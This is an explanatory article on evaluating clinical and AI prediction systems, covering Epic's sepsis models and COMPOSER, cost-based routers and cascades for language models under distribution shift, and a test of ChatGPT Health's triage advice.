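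The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who did not have sepsis, was 97.7%. Sepsis is so rare that an alert the researchers generated at random scored 98%.

Ostermayer and colleagues suspect that their patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black and had lower incomes, differed from those in Epic's original data. They didn't report the alert's accuracy for each group, so this remains a guess. Epic had also used a different definition of sepsis when it built the model.

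### Antibiotic orders as a predictor

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues list among the likely reasons for its poor results. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that raises its score after such an order can look accurate even though its alert tells them nothing new. It also gives lower scores to patients whose infections nobody has noticed, and those patients need the alert most.

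For example, a simple model might use only whether a patient has an antibiotic order. If 60% of patients with sepsis and 20% of patients without it have an order, the model's AUROC is 0.70. If researchers test only the scores calculated before any order, every patient has the same score and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

Kamran and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested version 1 in 2024. Its AUROC was 0.62 overall but 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they used only scores from before treatment began. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because patients who haven't yet been treated may also be harder to diagnose.

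Under Sepsis-3, the definition of sepsis most common in research, researchers treat an infection as suspected when hospital records show that staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. Antibiotics therefore help determine the answer that researchers check the model's prediction against, as well as the prediction itself.

Version 2 does much better on this test. When Wong and colleagues used only its scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, its AUROC fell slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

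### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays between 2023 and 2025, of which 7,401 (3.3%) involved sepsis. The patients came from the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. At each site, the researchers found the threshold at which version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases and calculated specificity and positive predictive value at that threshold.

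| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and stays | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

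Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site and every threshold. But all four sites had tuned version 2 to their own patients, so the results don't show how well it works without tuning.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. Its AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the tuned sites, so much of the improvement over version 1 may come from the new type of model rather than tuning. This evidence is weak because the studies had different patients and used different methods to select scores, and neither compared tuned and untuned versions on the same patients.

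The 60% figure also leaves out some cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour of care if no blood count was available yet, and excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. This removed 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

### The same score at different hospitals

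To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alarm threshold had to be set at 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Tuttle and colleagues note that Epic recommended 25 for hospitals first evaluating version 2. At that threshold, the alarm would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. It would have caught more than 60% at the other three sites, but with more false alarms than the table shows.

A higher threshold didn't always make an alert more reliable either. At Oregon, 26% of patients who reached a score of 29 had sepsis, but at MetroHealth only 20% of those who reached 35 did. A doctor who moved from Oregon to MetroHealth would have to relearn how worried to be about a given score.

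Tuning may explain part of the difference, because each site in effect has its own model and the models need not use the same scale. The patients also differ. Michigan and Oregon are referral centres for complex cases, and more of their sepsis began after patients had left the emergency department, when it is harder to predict. Longer stays would tend to raise the threshold, because they give the model more chances to produce a high score before sepsis begins, so they don't explain Michigan's low threshold.

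### Why the best ranking did not give the most reliable alerts

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The table's figures give the following results per 10,000 visits or stays.

| Per 10,000 visits or stays | Oregon | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 640 | 180 |
| Correct alerts | 384 | 108 |
| False alerts | 1,123 | 393 |
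| Share of alerts that are correct | 25% | 22% |

The results differ slightly from the published values because the inputs are rounded. MetroHealth had about a third as many false alerts, but even fewer correct ones. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's sepsis rate and kept its own specificity, about 51% of its alerts would have been correct.

MetroHealth's high AUROC may also be partly due to patients who were easy to rank. Half of its visits lasted about five hours or less. Dutta and colleagues broke down the results by type of visit at Mass General Brigham, where 68% of patients went home from the emergency department. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall figure, like the one for the chest X-rays pooled from two hospitals, includes many comparisons between patients from groups with very different risks.

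The AUROC was also lower in units with sicker patients. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Most intensive-care patients already have abnormal readings, so the model has less to distinguish them by. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) found a similar pattern at another hospital, where 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Part of that gap could reflect different numbers of patients.

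### How the definition of sepsis changes the results

Dutta and colleagues tested one tuned copy of version 2 on 198,494 visits and stays in a silent trial, in which the model scored patients in real time but staff didn't see the scores. They checked the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. SEP-1, which the government uses to measure hospital quality, relies on signs of inflammation, such as fever, along with organ failure. The Adult Sepsis Event, designed for public-health surveillance, requires organ failure and a sustained course of antibiotics.

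| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The last row is roughly the average positive predictive value across thresholds. The model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels, but its AUROC was highest under SEP-1. Its alerts were most often correct under Sepsis-3, partly because that definition counts more patients as cases. A vendor and a hospital could therefore report different results from the same scores if they used different definitions of sepsis.

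Results also depend on what counts as a correct alert. Most studies count each patient once, using their highest score, but staff have to deal with alerts as they appear. When Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed each score within 12 hours, it did for only 3–5% of scores above the threshold, so staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

Tuttle and colleagues found an even larger difference, with an AUROC of 0.86 when they counted patients and 0.62 when they counted individual predictions. They argue that counting patients overstates the model's performance. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so they had less time to trigger a false alarm. Counting patients also ignores false alarms early in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis. The 0.62 is an average of separate results for each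 hour after admission, so giving higher scores in the riskier first hours did not raise it. This may be why it is lower than the 0.75–0.85 that Wong and colleagues found with a 12-hour window.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms muted later alerts that would have been correct. A hospital should therefore test the model with its muting rule on.

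### Drift over time

A model that works well when a hospital installs it can get worse as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) studied this with intensive-care records from a Boston hospital in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*. They trained a neural network on patients from 2008–2010 to predict sepsis, then tested it on later patients. By 2017–2019 its AUROC had fallen by 0.090, the largest drop among the four outcomes they studied.

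They illustrated the effect with 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and an alert for anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%.

| Trained on | Tested on | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 25 | 4 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 32 | 5 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 29 | 3 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 23 | 4 |

Training on more recent patients recovered part of the loss. The researchers also tried several methods for finding patterns that stay the same over the years, but these did no better than ordinary training on the same data. The records were grouped into three-year periods, so the study can't show how quickly the model got worse or how often a hospital should retrain it.

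Dutta and colleagues saw no drift in version 2, but their study lasted less than six months. Staff didn't see the scores, so the study also couldn't detect changes that the alerts might cause. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders count toward the Sepsis-3 definition, so they can make a false alarm look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, where staff did see the alerts. They found no change in sepsis rates after version 2 arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. Early treatment could also cause the opposite error by preventing the organ failure that would have confirmed a correct alert.

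### COMPOSER, a model that can decline to answer

The Epic model gives a score even when a patient is unlike those it was trained on. COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego, can label such a case "indeterminate" instead. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) explains how it decides.

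Each hour, COMPOSER takes a patient's latest vital signs and laboratory results and gives less weight to older measurements. If a measurement is $\delta$ hours old, its weight is

$$w = 2\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha^2\delta/24}}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is a number that the model learns for each type of measurement. A new result has a weight of 1, and with $\alpha = 1$ a day-old result has a weight of 0.54. This lets the model take account of a result's age without learning how often each hospital orders tests, which could become a shortcut.

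A neural network then condenses the measurements into a shorter list of numbers. COMPOSER compares this list with two stored sets of training examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. For each set, it calculates the share of the $M$ stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new case:

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : \eta_i \ge \eta_{\text{new}}\}}{M}$$

$\eta$ is higher for a case that is less similar to the rest of the set. If $p$ is above 0.05 for either set, COMPOSER calculates a risk score. Otherwise, it labels the case indeterminate and gives no score. Suppose each set has 1,000 examples, and 30 of the sepsis examples and 120 of the others are at least as unusual as the new patient. The $p$ values are 0.03 and 0.12, so she gets a score. If only 40 of the others were at least as unusual, the second value would be 0.04 and her case would be indeterminate. This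 is a form of conformal prediction, but it tests whether a case is familiar instead of listing possible answers.

COMPOSER gave no score for about 8% of the hourly windows from patients who were developing sepsis and about 20% of the others. The developers chose the stored examples to avoid missing sepsis, which probably helped keep the rate lower for those patients. If 3% of windows are septic, 10,000 windows would include 24 unscored septic ones and 1,940 unscored others, so about 1.2% of the unscored windows would be septic. Typically, about 1% of patients with sepsis had no scored window in the period when a warning would have counted.

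Shashikumar and colleagues trained COMPOSER at San Diego and tested it at Emory. Its AUROC in the emergency department was similar at the two sites, 0.945 at San Diego and 0.938 at Emory, but at a fixed threshold the share of septic windows it caught fell from 78.1% at San Diego to 70.5% at Emory. The threshold still needed to be checked locally, even though COMPOSER declines unfamiliar cases.

In Emory's intensive-care units, COMPOSER produced about 85% fewer false alarms per patient hour than a simpler neural network that scored every case. The two models differed in other ways too, so abstention may not account for the whole reduction. The researchers also admit it isn't obvious what staff should do with an indeterminate case. If they treat it like a low score, a patient with too few measurements could seem safe.

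### COMPOSER in use

Two emergency departments in San Diego began showing COMPOSER's alerts to nurses in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared the next five months with the nearly two years before. COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, or fewer than two per nurse, and nurses responded to more than half by saying they would notify a doctor immediately.

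About 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted would have died without the alerts. Some 53.4% received all the recommended early care, compared with a predicted 48.4%.

The evidence that COMPOSER saved lives is encouraging but not conclusive. The actual death rate before the alerts was 10.3%, so more than half of the 1.9-point reduction depends on the statistical model's prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The study had no comparison group from the same months, and the fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. The study also didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. Because it tested the whole alert system, it can't show how much the ability to abstain contributed.

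The San Diego team has since added a language model that reads doctors' and nurses' notes, but only when COMPOSER's score is between 0.5 and 0.75 (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*). The model extracts symptoms, and separate calculators use them to rank possible diagnoses. The system sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

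In a live test on 754 emergency visits in 2024, COMPOSER alone caught 70.8% of sepsis cases, and 25.1% of its alerts were correct. Adding the language model raised the share of correct alerts to 58.2%, while the share of cases caught stayed the same. Sepsis occurred in 18.4% of these visits, far more than at the four health systems that tested Epic's model, so the two models' predictive values aren't comparable. Two clinicians reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so some of those alerts may still have been useful. But a score above 0.75 triggers an alert without checking the notes, so the language model can't filter out COMPOSER's most confident false alarms.

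## Routers that choose which language model answers

The San Diego sepsis system calls a language model only when COMPOSER's score falls in an uncertain middle range. Companies that run language models use similar systems to decide which model should answer a request, mainly because prices differ so much. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) lists August 2026 prices of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5 and $1.20 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Sending easy requests to the cheaper model saves money, and sometimes that model correctly answers a question that the expensive one gets wrong. But the system learns which requests are easy from past requests, which may not resemble the new ones.

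### Choosing before or after the first answer

A router reads the request and picks a model before any model has answered. A cascade sends the request to a cheap model first and keeps its answer if the confidence score is above a threshold. Otherwise, it escalates the request to a more expensive model.

Many routers predict two things about each model, the reward $\hat r$ (usually the chance of a right answer) and the cost $\hat c$ in dollars. For a request $x$ they choose the model $m$ with the highest value of

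$$\hat r(x,m) - \lambda\,\hat c(x,m)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a small model has a predicted 70% chance of being right and costs $0.0005 per answer, while a large one has an 85% chance and costs $0.01. With $\lambda = 10$, which treats a right answer as worth 10 cents, the small model scores 0.70 − 0.005 = 0.695 and the large one 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, so the router picks the large model. With $\lambda = 20$, a right answer is worth only 5 cents. The scores become 0.69 and 0.65, and the router picks the small model.

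The predicted reward is a confidence score for an answer that hasn't been generated yet. Suppose the small model is right only 40% of the time on an unfamiliar kind of request. Its true reward at $\lambda = 20$ is then 0.39, but the router still calculates 0.69 and sends the request to the small model. The large model's reward would have been 0.65 if it were as accurate on these requests as on familiar ones.

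A cascade judges an actual answer, but it pays for two answers whenever it escalates. With the same prices and 30% of requests escalated, the average cost is 0.0005 + 0.3 × 0.01 = $0.0035, about a third of the cost of always using the large model. If it escalated every request, it would cost slightly more than the large model alone, and every user would wait for two answers. Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, point out that a cascade gains its robustness from this extra computation rather than from a better first choice.

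### What the savings figures measure

Both designs are in commercial use. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) describes cascades as the dominant approach in production, and Bouchard (2026) says in *Is Escalation Worth It?* that they are widely used to cut costs. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) explain in *False Floors* that some companies also route requests for safety. But the savings researchers report come from benchmarks, not operators' bills.

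Varshney and colleagues at NVIDIA tested their router on three pools of models. They compared its accuracy with the best single model's and its cost with the most expensive model's.

| Pool | Best single model | Change in accuracy with the router | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 large models | 65.4% | +10.9 points | 74.3% |
| 20 small models | 71.2% | +4.2 points | 64.2% |
| 9 models of mixed size | 82.2% | +1.2 points | 29.3% |

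The gain was small in the mixed pool partly because all nine models got more than half of the questions right, so the choice of model often made no difference. The savings are also less impressive than they look, because the most expensive model may not be the most accurate and an operator might never have used it for every question. Another router saved 63.8% on the mixed pool but was 5.9 points less accurate than the best single model, so a large saving doesn't show that a router works well.

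Choosing models from a fixed table is much simpler and can also save money. Lee tested 14 current models on 294 questions, covering seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi, and then chose one model for each combination of task type and language. The chosen models answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, while the best single model answered 245 correctly for $7.69. Lee chose the table's entries using the same 294 questions, so these figures are probably too favourable. The table also has no entries for other types of task or other languages.

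Lee cites a comparison of 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, in which the top five methods were on average only 0.22 percentage points apart. The best method was still 10 to 30 points below an ideal router, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever there is one. Lee also cites a study in which several recent routers, some of them commercial, didn't reliably beat the best single model.

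### How a router learns to recognise the task

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, offer an explanation for why such different routers perform alike. They used two datasets of recorded results. RouterBench records the score and cost of 11 models on each of 34,771 prompts, and SPROUT covers 13 models and 43,887 prompts. Researchers can use these records to calculate how well any router would have done, without running the models again. The models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 2 in RouterBench and GPT-4o in SPROUT, are now old.

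Each collection combines several existing benchmarks, which Torti and colleagues call families. RouterBench has seven families, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems that need a worked answer).

The basic router uses a text encoder to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a new prompt, the router finds the 100 training prompts with the most similar embeddings, called the prompt's nearest neighbours. It averages each model's rewards and costs on those 100 prompts and puts the averages into the formula. If the small model got 70 of the 100 right, its predicted reward is 0.70.

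When the training data included every benchmark family, 95.5% of a RouterBench prompt's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own family, compared with about 30% for random picks. On SPROUT the figure was 97.3%. The router was therefore mostly looking up which model did best on the prompt's benchmark family.

Torti and colleagues measured utility, the actual reward minus cost weighted by $\lambda$, and averaged it over 13 values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 500. On familiar RouterBench families, the nearest-neighbour router scored 0.7282, compared with 0.6994 for the best single model. A fixed table like Lee's, with one model per family, scored 0.7212, which is about three-quarters of the router's gain. The router had therefore learned something about individual prompts, but less than its full gain would imply. It could do well on a random test by recognising which family a prompt came from, much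 as an X-ray classifier can by recognising the hospital.

### When the task is new

Torti and colleagues then removed one family at a time from the training data and tested the router on the missing family. The router still found 100 nearest neighbours for each prompt, because it always takes the closest ones available, however distant. On average, a single other family supplied 78.4% of these neighbours on RouterBench and 84.1% on SPROUT. The router's evidence therefore still looked consistent, even though it came from a different kind of task.

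The router now did no better than always using the best single model. Its utility was 0.6615 on RouterBench, compared with 0.6618 for that model, and 0.7529 on SPROUT, compared with 0.7575.

On RouterBench, the family that supplied the most neighbours was rarely the best guide to which model to choose. For each held-out family and each value of $\lambda$, the researchers identified the training family whose results best predicted the differences between models. That family also supplied the most neighbours in only 7 of 91 combinations, compared with about 15 expected from picking a family at random.

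### Why similar topics gave bad advice

Prompts on similar topics can need different kinds of answer. When prompts were matched by meaning, the neighbours of GSM8K's school maths problems were mainly in MMLU, which also contains mathematics. But GSM8K problems require a worked solution rather than the choice among four options that MMLU uses.

The format probably matters because it affects the price. In an invented example, a strong model is right 85% of the time and a cheap one 65%, whatever the format. A multiple-choice answer costs $0.001 from the strong model and $0.0001 from the cheap one, and a worked solution costs ten times as much from either. With $\lambda = 50$, a router that uses multiple-choice neighbours scores the strong model at 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 and the cheap one at 0.65 − 0.005 = 0.645, so it chooses the strong model. But the maths problem needs a worked solution, so the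 true scores are 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35 for the strong model and 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60 for the cheap one. The router chose the wrong model even though its accuracy estimates were exactly right.

Prompts in the same family usually share a format, so a router that finds neighbours in the right family also matches the format without checking for it. This fails when the router has no examples from that family.

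### Replacing the embeddings with hidden states

Torti and colleagues compared prompts differently, using hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. To get each hidden state, they ran the prompt partway through the model and took the numbers inside the network at the prompt's last token. An embedding model is trained to match texts by meaning, but this model was trained to answer instructions, so its hidden state may contain more information about what kind of answer the prompt needs.

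On RouterBench, the share of neighbours with the same answer format as the prompt rose from 76.4% to 99.9%, and on SPROUT it rose from 58.9% to 90.2%. Utility on held-out families also rose, as the table shows.

| How the system chooses a model | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Nearest neighbours by meaning | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Nearest neighbours by meaning, same answer format only | 0.6974 | 0.7584 |
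| Nearest neighbours by hidden state | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Weighted families, by meaning | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
| Weighted families, by hidden state | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |

On RouterBench, allowing only neighbours with the same answer format gave over 90% of the improvement without using hidden states. On SPROUT it gave only about a quarter, so the hidden states must contain other useful information that hasn't been identified.

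The weighted-families method replaces the neighbour search with a classifier trained to tell the training families apart. If the classifier scores a new prompt as 60% like one family and 40% like another, the router weights each model's average results on those families 60/40. On RouterBench, this method worked as well with ordinary embeddings as nearest neighbours did with hidden states, so part of the original failure came from relying too heavily on one family.

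GSM8K accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the improvement from hidden states on RouterBench, and one family accounts for about nine-tenths of the improvement on SPROUT. On MuSR, a SPROUT family of long reasoning puzzles, hidden states made the router significantly worse, so switching to them would have worsened routing for an operator whose new requests resemble MuSR.

Better cost estimates produced most of the gain on RouterBench. Utility rose to 0.6965 when the researchers replaced only the cost estimates with those from the hidden states, and to 0.6754 when they replaced only the reward estimates. On SPROUT, the reward estimates mattered more. With $\lambda = 0$, where cost doesn't count, no router they tested beat the best single model on new families. Routing could lower the cost of getting answers of a given quality on unfamiliar tasks, but it didn't make the answers more accurate.

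### How the loss depends on the size of the shift

Varshney and colleagues also ran a milder test than leaving out a whole family, using their mixed pool, which includes more recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They trained routers on science and technology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and tested them on its humanities and social science questions. For comparison, they gave the same test questions to routers trained on every subject and benchmark.

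They then removed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, from the training data and tested the routers on 1,225 of its questions. The table shows how much accuracy each router lost in the two tests compared with a version trained on all the data.

| Router | New subjects, same benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Varshney and colleagues' hidden-state router | 0.74 points | 11.43 points |
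| Nearest neighbours | 0.43 points | 6.37 points |
| Separate network for each model | 0.40 points | 26.20 points |
| One network for all models | 1.26 points | 12.08 points |
| Matrix factorisation | 4.11 points | 22.61 points |
| GraphRouter | 5.68 points | 17.06 points |

Four of the six routers lost less than 1.3 points on new subjects, so a change of topic doesn't always make a router fail. The format stayed the same, and the models that were good at science questions were probably also good at history questions. But the router that lost least on new subjects lost most on the new benchmark, where its accuracy fell from 39.0% to 12.8%, so its result on the mild shift was a poor guide to its result on the severe one.

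A router that loses little accuracy isn't necessarily accurate either. The nearest-neighbour router lost least on the new benchmark, but its accuracy was only 29.8% even with full training data. The hidden-state router was right on 32.9% of the questions after losing 11.43 points. It was also better at predicting which questions each model would get right, with an average AUROC of 0.637. The others reached at most 0.554, only slightly better than guessing.

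Results on other unseen tasks also vary widely. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested two learned routers on three unfamiliar benchmarks, where they averaged 44.6% and 52.5%, compared with 64.5% for always using the largest model. The paper's own router averaged 66.1%. It beat the largest model on one of the three benchmarks, where the other two routers did worse than the smallest model.

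*FlexRouter* (2026) reports that its router works well on new tasks, but its test is easier because the router picks ten models for each prompt instead of one. With a large pool of models, its success rate was about 99% on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In one version with a medium-sized pool, the rate fell from 90.6% on familiar tasks to 84.9% on unfamiliar ones. An operator would also need a way to find the right answer among the ten.

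*Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026) observes that most routers are still tied to the tasks and models in their training data. It describes an attempt to avoid this by training one router across many different settings. Adding a new model is a separate problem, because the router has no record of which questions that model gets right.

### Cascades that stop escalating

A cascade can work without recognising the task, but only if the cheap model is less confident when it is wrong. When inputs differ from familiar cases, this can stop being true without any visible sign.

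In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) tested a cascade of two image classifiers. The cascade kept the small network's answer when its confidence was at least 0.7 and otherwise passed the image to a larger one. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the small network alone was 75.2% accurate, the large one 94.1%, and the cascade 92.2% while sending about half of the images to the large network.

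The researchers then used sequences of images that gradually changed, for example with increasing blur or snow. The cascade's accuracy fell to 80–85%, so it needed the large network more than before, but it sent only 34–39% of the images there. An operator would have seen costs fall. The answers also changed less from one frame to the next, which could look like reliability.

In a separate test with noisy images, the large network was still much more accurate than the small one at the mildest noise level (84% against 67%). But the small network's confidence had become a poor guide to which images should go to the large network, and Mitra and colleagues estimate that this reduced the cascade's accuracy by about 19 points. On CIFAR-100, both networks were less than 10% accurate at the most severe noise level, so escalating every image would not have helped.

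These are small image networks, so the figures don't apply to language models. Language models plausibly have the same weakness, because their confidence scores are often poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) simulated cascades that scored students' work, using 2,100 scoring decisions and each small model's stated confidence. One of the three small models gave nearly the same confidence for every decision, and no threshold brought its cascade close to the large model's results. If a model's stated confidence is always between 90% and 95%, raising the threshold from 89% to 96% changes the share of requests it escalates from none to all.

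Cascades can be worthwhile when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Bouchard found that, on five benchmarks, two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best choice of a single model. In simulations where confidence was a very good guide to whether the current model was right, adding more models helped on four of the five benchmarks.

*Conformal Cascade* explains that an operator who wants at most 5% wrong answers can't calculate the threshold in advance. She has to find it using labelled examples, and repeat this whenever the models or the difficulty of the requests change. The paper proposes accepting an answer only when a conformal prediction set contains no other, though conformal prediction's guarantee can also fail under distribution shift.

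### How the baseline changes the verdict

Torti and colleagues chose their best single model using only the training families, as an operator would have to. Many evaluations instead pick the model that scores best on the test data. Bhatti and Vaddina show how much this choice can matter for a safety router, which tries to send each request to a model that won't give a harmful answer.

Suppose an operator can use model A or model B. On the kinds of request she has seen, A gives harmful answers to 10% and B to 15%, so she would choose A. On a new kind of request, the rates are 30% for A and 12% for B. A router with a rate of 20% on the new requests is better than A, which she would otherwise have used. A researcher who picks the best model from the test results would compare the router with B and conclude that the router had failed.

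Bhatti and Vaddina used 44 models' recorded answers to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They held out whole categories for testing and drew many smaller pools from the 44 models. The table gives the average share of harmful answers.

| Models in the pool | Best model on the training categories | Router | Best model on the test categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0% | 22.3% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 19.5% | 18.1% | 12.8% |
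| 5 | 16.2% | 13.9% | 6.5% |
| 44 | 11.3% | 8.2% | 0.0% |

The router did better on average than the model an operator would have chosen, but worse than the one chosen with hindsight. Hindsight helps more when there are more models to pick from. With all 44 in the pool, every test had at least one model that gave no harmful answers.

The researchers also split the same requests at random, so that every category could appear in training. Choosing a model with hindsight then gave an advantage of only 0.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 4.5 to 11.3 points when categories were held out. With the random split, the router beat even the model chosen with hindsight. A random split therefore makes a safety router look good, even though the router is meant to handle requests unlike those it has already seen.

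Even against the fair baseline, the result in the table is weak evidence for routing. The median difference was zero, and nearly all of the average gain came from choosing a better single model. With three or more models in the pool, the router sent every request in a test to the same model.

The size of the baseline effect is also uncertain. It depends heavily on one category, copyright. For pairs of models, the advantage of hindsight was 4.1 points larger with categories held out than under a random split, but only 1.1 points larger without copyright. The effect also depends on how harm is defined. With all 44 models, the advantage of hindsight was 11.3 points when an answer counted as harmful if either of two AI judges labeled it harmful, and 1.2 points with one of those judges alone. Only three of seven safety datasets passed the test that the researchers had set in advance. On a large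 general routing benchmark with its full pool of 20 models, hindsight made no difference.

Torti and colleagues' figures show a similar effect on ordinary tasks. The best single model had a utility of 0.6994 on RouterBench when it was chosen using data from every family, and 0.6618 when the test family was left out. The loss came entirely from the choice of model, since the models' recorded answers were the same. With $\lambda = 0$, where the model was chosen for accuracy alone, there was almost no difference, so the choice transferred poorly only when it had to balance accuracy and cost.

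Sometimes it isn't clear which model is best. Lee compared the 14 models in ten ways, by changing the scoring rules or looking at one language at a time, and five different models came first in at least one comparison. Lee also ran the whole test twice with identical settings, and 5.4% of the individual results changed. One leading model got 249 of the 294 questions right in one run and 252 in the other, a difference of about one percentage point. If a router beats the best single model by that much in a test of this size, the lead may just be chance.

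## Chatbots that tell people how urgently to seek care

In a 2026 poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, and 41% of those users said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. A chatbot that advises people on whether they need a doctor works as a routing system, directing them to stay home, visit a clinic or go to an emergency department. No clinician checks the advice first, so only the patient can catch a mistake.

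OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) at Mount Sinai in New York tested it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added measurements such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 cases under 16 conditions, which produced 960 answers. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone else had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

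Three physicians independently used clinical guidelines to choose the right level of urgency for each case, and they agreed closely. For half of the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table covers the other half, which had one right answer.

| Right answer | Cases | Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
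| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 answers to emergency cases (51.6%), recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. In all 33, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. The other 48% of emergency answers were right, but some press accounts give 48% as the under-triage rate, probably because that number appears beside the words "most dangerous failures" in the paper's abstract.

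### Which emergencies it missed

The four emergency cases cover only severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acid builds up in the blood of someone with diabetes. The table shows how many answers under-triaged each case.

| | Symptoms only | With measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

In the asthma case with measurements, ChatGPT Health identified the slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but then discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. In the diabetes case, it correctly identified mild ketoacidosis but sometimes treated other laboratory results as reassuring.

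The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. None of ChatGPT Health's 128 answers about these recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the trouble came in more complicated cases with an "element of time". For example, a patient with worsening asthma may look fairly well now but be in danger in a few hours.

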